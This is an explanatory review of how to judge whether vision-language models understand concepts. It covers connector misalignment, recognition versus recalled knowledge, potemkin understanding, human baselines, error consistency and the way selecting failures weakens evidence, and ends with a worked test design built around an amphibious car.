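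Two photographs of small birds on branches had almost the same captions, with a similarity score of 0.97 (the maximum is 1), but the pictures scored −0.06. The caption and picture scores differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs of captioned photographs. On average, similarity scores from a vision model and a text model differed 3.3 times as much as scores from two text models.

The other part concerns analogies. In many language models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The team collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model. The team also proved that a linear map, the simplest kind of connector, can map one set of vectors exactly to another only if every such relation in the first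 set also holds in the second. It concludes that no linear map can match pictures to words.

The analogies don't fully support that conclusion, because the theorem applies to each direction of mapping separately. Relations that hold among words but not among pictures rule out a linear map from words to pictures, whereas a vision-language model needs one from pictures to words. In the team's own small example, one model represents four concepts as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another represents them as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). No linear map takes the first set to the second, since 4 is four times 1 but (4, 2) is not four times (1, 1). But a linear map can take the second set to the first by dropping the second number. A connector might likewise drop whatever pictures contain and words don't.

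Many of the analogies also involve countries and capitals, which photographs don't show well. A vision model that can't connect Paris to France may still represent cars and boats in a way that suits their names.

The team's training experiment is more convincing. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 using a vision encoder that had learned to classify pictures but had never learned from text. They removed a few simple concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the paired pictures and text. The encoder could recognize these things, and the language model already knew the words. If the encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors had the same structure, a connector trained on everything else should have worked for pizza too, much as a map trained on some English and Spanish words can translate others.

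| Model | Held-out concepts removed | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages measure how often the model named the concept in a picture of it. The larger model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. The pizza description is quite good, which suggests that the model had captured the pizza's appearance and lacked only the link to its name. The same could happen with an amphibious car. The encoder may distinguish it from other cars and the language model may have been trained on text about it, but if hardly any captioned pictures connect its appearance with its name, the model may answer "convertible".

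The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because real rare objects usually have a few captioned pictures, and LLaVA normally uses an encoder that has learned from captions. It also doesn't settle how scale affects the problem. The larger model did better than the small one on the missing concepts, but the two differed in more than size.

To connect misalignment with known failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in their vision encoder. Versions whose encoder matched the language model better tended to do better on four tests that such models often fail, including the one with extra legs. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero, so it is less likely that some encoders were simply better at everything. But an encoder that captures objects in more detail might both match the language model better and make legs easier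 to count, without the better match causing the better counting.

The team acknowledges that it hasn't shown that repairing the misalignment reduces the failures, and that the misalignment may be only one of several causes. ByteDance's models have improved quickly on the leg-counting benchmark. This shows that models can improve a lot despite any misalignment that remains, but it doesn't refute a claim about size alone, since the company may also have changed the training.

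### Whether reasoning helps a model recognize things

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets an evaluator check what they took the picture to show. Min and colleagues did this in November 2026 with four such models and 1,257 questions that require knowledge about the thing pictured. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the thing for something else. When the team replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

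This seems to contradict Vo's team, who found that unknown facts were the most common problem. But the two teams measured recognition differently. Min's models had to come up with the identity themselves, whereas Vo's only had to accept the right name and reject three random ones, so an unsure model could pass Vo's test and fail Min's. Vo's questions may also have covered more obscure facts, such as the height range of a sweet cherry tree, and Min's models were newer. An evaluator can't assume that the balance between failing to recognize and failing to know found in one study will hold for another model and set of questions.

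Reasoning at length didn't prevent misidentification. The experiment with Saint Peter's keys showed that a distinctive detail did help. Even when Min's team inserted the detail just after the model had proposed a wrong name, accuracy rose by 7.2 points, while a general description of the picture lowered it by 0.7.

The team then trained two versions of Qwen3.5 with an extra reward for mentioning such details. When shown a lake from above, the original model went by its shape and answered "Sea of Galilee", whereas the newly trained model noticed the evaporation ponds at the southern end and answered "Dead Sea". Averaged over three recognition tests, the two models gained 1.9 and 2.1 points, of which rewarding correct answers alone accounted for 1.2. None of the things in the tests had appeared in this training, so the models must have made better use of names they already knew. The gains are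 small, though, and more than 60% of the answers were still wrong. Looking for clues can't help much if the model has never learned the name or the picture contains no clue.

Kim and Ji had found something similar in 2024. Ordinary step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4V's accuracy at identifying species from 18.8% to between 20.3% and 24.4%. Asking the model to list the most distinctive visible features before answering raised its accuracy to 53.1%. The same request didn't help the open models of the time, perhaps because they couldn't pick out the features reliably.

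### Knowing what a thing looks like

A model can also have the right name and still not know what the thing looks like, apart from what the picture shows. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, built a test of this kind of knowledge, VC-VQA, also published in November 2026. Its 30,000 questions fall into three equal groups:

- **Other pictures.** The answer depends on how the thing looks in a different picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event or how a building looked in an earlier period.
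- **From look to fact.** The model has to find something in the picture from a description and recall a fact about it, such as where the man in the grey suit was born.
- **From fact to look.** The model has to start from a fact and find the matching thing in the picture, such as the colour of the suit on the man who was born in Ohio.

Without any way to look things up, the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 57.1% right. Ma's team then gave the models the names of the relevant things in the picture. The table shows accuracy without and with the names:

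| Model | Other pictures | From look to fact | From fact to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0%, 57.5% | 60.2%, 88.4% | 54.1%, 93.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 53.2%, 55.7% | 57.8%, 88.2% | 51.7%, 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.6%, 57.7% | 23.8%, 77.0% | 32.0%, 81.9% |

Across all the models, the names added about 39 points on the last two groups and about one point on the first. A name evidently gives a model access to facts it learned from text, but not to how the thing looks elsewhere. A model told that a car is an Amphicar might recall that it comes from West Germany and still be unable to say what its propellers look like in a photograph taken from the front.

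Some of the pictures show public figures, so part of GPT-5.4's jump from 23.8% to 77.0% may reflect a refusal to name people rather than an inability to recognize them. On questions about other pictures, all 21 models scored between 42.8% and 58.0%, and small models did about as well as large ones. One possible explanation is that the picture the model is given often shows the answer already, since a building or a person may look much the same in two photographs. If so, those scores overstate how much the models remember about appearances.

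Qwen3-VL comes in versions that reason before answering and versions that don't, so the results also allow a rough comparison of the two. Overall, the smaller reasoning model scored slightly lower than its counterpart (37.4% against 39.3%), and the larger one scored higher (42.5% against 39.9%). Most of the larger model's gain came from questions that start from a fact and return to the picture, where accuracy rose from 31.3% to 38.2%. Neither reasoning model improved on questions about other pictures. The versions also differ in their training, but the pattern makes sense because a model can recheck only the pictures it has been given while it reasons.

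## What a failure shows about the model's concept

Suppose an evaluator has checked the label, the photograph and the wording of the question, and a model still answers that an Amphicar would sink. To conclude that the model lacks the concept of an amphibious car, the evaluator has to assume that anything with the concept would have answered correctly. Teachers make a similar assumption when they mark exams, and it usually holds for students, but there are reasons to doubt that it holds for models.

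### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work. Nobody can ask a student about every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each leads to regular mistakes. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the problem.

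The team puts this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each possible example a 1 if it belongs to the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which this holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, no person answers all the questions in a keystone set correctly without having the concept.

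Here is an invented case with pictures, in which people have only three possible interpretations of the word "boat":

| Picture | Built to carry people on water (correct) | Anything on the water | Anything with a pointed front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorboat on a lake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorboat on a trailer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Floating log | No | Yes | No |
| Racing car | No | No | Yes |

People who think that a boat is anything on the water will get the motorboat on the trailer wrong, and those who go by the pointed front will get the racing car wrong. Those two pictures are therefore a keystone set. Suppose a model uses a rule that no person would, and calls anything made of glossy white plastic a boat. If both motorboats are white and the racing car is red, the model gets all four pictures right, even though it would reject a wooden canoe and accept a white plastic bathtub.

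Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legendary fake villages. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but still misinterprets the concept. Questions designed for people are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

### Defining a concept and then using it

To see whether models have potemkin understanding, the team asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what it is. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then tested how well the models could use the concepts that they had defined correctly:

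| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 |

The team doubled the error rate for the task with the 0.55 score so that guessing would score 1, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The other two figures are plain error rates.

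In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't. The team argues that no person would give this combination of answers. They also had models produce examples of a concept and later judge whether those examples fit it. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as guessing would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04, so even at the time some models rarely contradicted themselves.

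The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The team shows examples of mistakes that, in its view, someone who understood the concept would not make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Some of the questions also look hard. For the psychological concepts, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts in behavioural science supplied the right answers. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably get some of those wrong too. A definition may also be too little to count as a keystone, but when the team also required correct answers to some of the classification questions, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

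These rates come from text tasks and from models that are now old, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current model misunderstands pictures. The argument still applies to pictures, and image classifiers provide a clear example. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on pictures speckled with random black and white pixels. It then did no better than chance on pictures with another kind of noise, although the two kinds look much alike to people. Networks trained on the second kind had beaten people at recognizing objects through it. A person who can recognize a dog through one kind of noise can recognize it through the other, so one test is enough for people, but it wasn't enough for those networks.

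Heidemann's team edited a black bill out of a picture, and the classifier still detected it. This case is similar, since no exam for people would include such a picture.

The argument's requirement of a single correct interpretation fits in-between objects badly. People disagree about whether an Amphicar is a boat, so that question can't belong to a keystone set. A keystone set can include "Could this vehicle cross the lake?", because that question has a right answer regardless of what people call the vehicle.

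### Failing a test despite having the concept

Models can pass or fail for reasons that people can't. Strictly, by the definition of an interpretation, a single wrong answer means that f is not f\*. Teachers allow for slips because they know that a student who understands haikus may still miscount syllables when tired, and they have a fair idea of what such slips look like. An evaluator has much less idea of what a slip looks like in a model. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on ImageNet collapsed when Kisel's team asked for the number of a class instead of its name, which would be a very strange way for a person to fail.

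Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, and gives two examples of how it has helped in studying other minds. In the first, infants stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on something, which showed that they knew something about gravity even though they were too clumsy to keep hold of their toys. In the second, researchers thought that a chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because its throat can't make the sounds, so they taught a chimpanzee sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much more likely that it lacked the capacity for language itself.

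Firestone draws three rules for comparing people with machines from earlier experiments:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing and a network answers "dog". When one team made the networks receive the picture through a simulated retina, the alterations needed to fool them also led people to answer "dog" after a brief look.
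- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from the networks' own labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops abruptly. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually, until another team chose the patches to suit the networks. Their accuracy then dropped abruptly too.

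In each case, a difference that had seemed deep shrank when the comparison was fairer. For the Amphicar, the rule about labels matters most. An evaluator who compares a classifier limited to COCO's 80 categories with people who can answer "amphibious car" is measuring the effect of the restricted label list. Firestone also suggests looking at lower-ranked answers. Two visitors to Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble" without seeing different things, if each would have given the other's answer second. Similarly, a classifier that ranks "convertible" first and "amphibian" second may have recognized both aspects of the car, even though its top answer names only one.

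Some failures remain even when the test is fair. In an experiment Firestone cites, nine networks had to learn whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, the best network was still at chance after a million training examples, whereas people needed six. The shapes were easy to make out, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so none of the three rules explains the gap. Firestone concludes only that those network designs had trouble with the same-different relation, and today's vision-language models are built differently.

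*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers tend to apply the distinction in one direction. Psychologists watch both for students who pass without competence because they cheat and for students who fail despite competence because they panic, but people who study language models mostly watch for cheating. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the tests are also often uneven, since people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question. The book-length survey calls the two opposite mistakes "anthropomorphism", reading human-like traits into a model too easily, and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human.

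An evaluator who could always blame a failure on performance would never find a missing concept. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes up a definition by Harding and Sharadin, who hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". By that standard, a single success or failure doesn't settle anything, which seems right. But somebody has to decide which conditions are suitable, and that decision is worth little if it is made after the results are in. It is better to name the suspected obstacle, remove it and test again. Vo's team did this with the five-legged animals. When they told o4-mini that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, it stopped giving the usual number but still couldn't count them. This second failure is better evidence against the model than the original wrong answers.

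### People's scores depend on the test too

Comparisons between models and people often omit the human results or describe them vaguely. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers introducing tests that use questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

To find out how much such details matter, the team gave people 960 questions from ten existing tests under four conditions. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and they saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. They got 66.9% right with a brief look and the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they knew the question beforehand and could take their time. On one test, the gap between the best and worst conditions reached 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat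 people who had the brief look and saw the question only afterwards, but only six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. The same models could therefore be "above human level" or not on the same questions, depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which most papers leave out.

People also failed for reasons unrelated to their concepts. V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%. The people in Kang's study scored at most 60.6%, even though they chose between only two answers, probably because the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. On one of these questions, 13 of the 14 models that read picture and question together were right, but no more than two of the five people in any condition were. An evaluator should not conclude from such errors that the people lacked the relevant concept, and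 the same applies to a model that receives a shrunken picture.

### Whether models and people fail on the same images

The keystone argument depends on whether models misunderstand things in human ways. One way to look for evidence is to check whether they fail on the same pictures as people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this called error consistency, which Ollikka's team later used on rotated objects. It starts from the agreement that two observers would reach by chance, given their accuracies p₁ and p₂:

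expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, or κ, is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of images and agree on 84% of them. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Nearly all of the 84% agreement follows from both being accurate.

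With 100 images, each observer in the example makes ten mistakes, and they share two of them, where chance predicts one. The difference between a κ of 0.11 and a κ of 0 is therefore a single image. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that the uncertainty remains large in bigger experiments, and that even with 400 images the 95% interval can be about 0.2 wide. They also explain what κ means for two equally accurate observers. Their κ would be 0.11 if one copied the other on 11% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

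Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Agreement between people's errors had a κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, reached only 0.068 with people, and CORnet, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, reached 0.066. Between the two networks, κ was 0.711. *LAION-C* (2025) reported values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on heavily distorted pictures. Klein's team reanalysed earlier results and confirmed the gap between people and machines, but found that many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

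A low κ is weak evidence that a model has a different concept. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so people with the same everyday concepts can evidently make quite different mistakes.

κ is also misleading when one observer is much more accurate than the other, because the gap limits how high it can go. If a person is right on 90% of images and a model on 60%, the most they can agree on is 70%, which gives a κ of 0.29 even if the model also misses every image the person misses. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. A model that recognized every amphibious car would have a κ of zero with a person who missed a few, but that would be no reason to doubt the model's concept.

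A high κ doesn't prove much either. Geirhos's team calls shared errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. The measure records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if the label is "car" and a person calls an Amphicar a boat while a model calls it a teapot, the two count as agreeing. For questions about concepts, the content of the wrong answers matters more than whether both were wrong.

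Within those limits, Kang's results suggest that newer designs may fail in somewhat more human ways. Models such as CLIP, which process the picture and the text separately, shared errors mostly with people who had only glimpsed the picture, and about as much as their accuracy alone would predict. Models that process the picture and the question together, as most current vision-language models do, tended to share errors with people who had looked for as long as they liked, and more than their accuracy would predict. The more a model's mistakes resemble people's, the safer it is to test it with questions designed for people, though Kang and colleagues do not conclude that such models work as people do.

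### How the search for failures changes their meaning

Evaluators usually try many pictures and publish the striking failures, and this selection greatly affects how much a failure proves.

In an invented example, a model with the concept of an amphibious car fails on 5% of odd pictures, and a model without it fails on 60%. If the evaluator picks one picture in advance and the model fails on it, that failure is 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the model lacks the concept. Someone who initially gave both possibilities equal odds should now be about 92% sure that the concept is missing.

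Now suppose the evaluator tries 50 pictures and reports that the model failed on at least one. For the model with the concept, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. For the model without it, the chance is practically 100%. The ratio is now only 1.08, and the undecided reader should go from 50% to 52%. The evidence weakens quickly as the search gets longer:

| Pictures tried | Chance of a failure with the concept | Chance without it | Ratio |
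|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| 5 | 23% | 99% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.08 |

The search does no harm if the evaluator reports every result. Three failures in 50 pictures would be overwhelming evidence that the model has the concept, because a model without it should fail about 30 times. A reader who sees only the three failures could conclude the opposite. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, so 50 photographs of one Amphicar at the same lake would count as far fewer.

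A failure found by searching still proves that the model can fail in that way, which may be all an engineer needs to know. In the Tempe crash, investigators had a record of what the software had computed, so they could trace the cause without estimating how often such failures happen.

### Tests made of questions that models got wrong

Selection also shapes whole benchmarks. *ImageNet-M* consists of 68 images on which strong classifiers had made bad mistakes. For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about very varied pictures. They tried each question on three or four leading models and revised it until at least one answered incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 15 models in their final results, at 64.0%.

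Part of the difficulty comes from how the questions are selected. If every question must be one that at least one of four models gets wrong, the four can't average more than 75% at the time of selection, however good they are. With three models the limit is 67%. Suppose that four models each get 90% of ordinary draft questions right and that their mistakes are independent. Each would then score about 71% on the selected questions, compared with about 74% if they got 98% of the drafts right. A reader who saw only these scores could hardly tell a model that fails on one ordinary question in ten from a model that fails on one in fifty.

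This can't explain all of *WorldBench*'s results, because models that the team hadn't used to select the questions did no better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.7% and Grok 4.2 scored 53.3%. If the selected questions had only caught random errors by particular models, other models should have done well on them. Either the models shared many of the same weaknesses, or some of the questions were faulty.

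Faulty questions are a particular risk with this method, because models get them wrong regardless of what they know. Their share of the test also grows as models improve. Suppose that 2% of draft questions have the wrong answer recorded and that all four models miss those. If each model gets 90% of the sound questions right, faulty ones make up about 6% of the finished test. If each gets 98% right, the share rises to 21%. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues reviewed the questions in several rounds and had outside volunteers check a sample of 100.

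The paper describes its questions as intuitive for people but reports no human accuracy. The people in the study only compared how varied the pictures in different benchmarks were. One question asks which way the longest scratch on a pair of plastic clogs runs, and it would be useful to know how many people can find it. Without human accuracy for comparison, a score of 64% shows that the questions are hard for models, but not whether people would do better.

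Ollikka's team handled a similar problem well by also reporting results for the poses that their selection classifier recognized. Anyone who builds a test from failures can do the same by keeping a random sample of the questions the models answered correctly.

### A test for the amphibious car

An evaluator could combine all this in one test of whether a model has the concept of an amphibious car. The evaluator should finalize the pictures, questions and scoring before running any model, and report every result.

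The test needs about 20 photographs of amphibious cars of several makes. If the invented failure rates above were right, a model with the concept would fail on about one of the 20 and a model without it on about 12, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The controls are photographs of well-known cars, motorboats (some of them on trailers), and ordinary convertibles that are as obscure as the amphibious cars. The evaluator could also edit a hull and propellers onto a photograph of an ordinary van to make a vehicle that no caption in the training data describes.

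Failures on different photographs give more evidence than repeated failures on the same one. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked current models to follow coloured paths through a picture, three times per picture. When a model failed on a picture in two of the runs, it gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. A few repeats can still help separate a stable error from a one-off error, but they don't count as independent failures.

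**Questions.** Each question goes into a new conversation, so that one answer can't give away the next:

1. What is this? The model answers freely, and in a separate round it chooses from a list that includes "convertible", "speedboat" and "amphibious car".
2. Does it have wheels? Is a propeller visible, and if so, where?
3. Could it cross the lake? Could it then drive home?
4. The third question again, with a written description of the vehicle's parts in place of the picture.

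The ordinary convertibles and motorboats get the same questions. Otherwise a model could pass by answering "yes" to everything.

The evaluator makes two edited copies of each photograph in which the propellers are visible. One copy has plain bodywork painted over the propellers, and the other has a patch of the same size over something irrelevant, such as the number plate. The answer to "Is a propeller visible?" should change only in the first copy. For an Amphicar, the answer about crossing the lake may reasonably stay the same in both, because anyone who recognizes the car knows that it floats. On the edited van, which nobody could recognize, covering the propellers should make a careful observer less sure that it can cross.

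About 50 people answer the same questions as the model, with the same pictures and lists of options. They read the question first and look for as long as they like, as Kang's team recommends. They should also be able to zoom in, since the propellers are small. If they get practice examples, the model should get them too.

The pattern of answers then matters more than the total score:

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
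|---|---|
| The model often misnames ordinary cars and boats too | The weakness is general or comes from the set-up, and the amphibious cars add little |
| It misnames amphibious cars about as often as equally obscure convertibles | The cars are too little known, and their mixture of features isn't the problem |
| It gives the wrong name but is right about the parts and what the vehicle can do | It lacks the name but has much of the concept |
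| It misses visible parts but answers correctly from the written description | The fault is in how it processes the picture |
| It is right about the parts but wrong about the lake, even with the written description | It doesn't connect the parts with what they do, which is the best evidence of a missing concept |
| It gives the right name but still reports a propeller after the evaluator has covered it | It answers from what it has learned about the car, and not from the picture |
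| People are divided or wrong as well | The picture or question is unclear, or has no single right answer |
| It is right throughout, including on the edited van | It probably has the concept |

Several of these can be true of one model. As with the tree of tests in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, an early failure can also hide a later one. A model that can't make out the propellers may also be unable to explain them, so every model gets the written description, not only those that fail on the pictures.

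The last row includes "probably" because of the keystone argument. A person who got all of this right would certainly have the concept, but a model might have passed by using a rule that nobody thought to test, like the one about glossy white plastic. The evaluator can reduce that risk by asking someone who hasn't seen the test to write questions about new vehicles, such as a bus with a hull or a bicycle with floats, and then running the model on them once.
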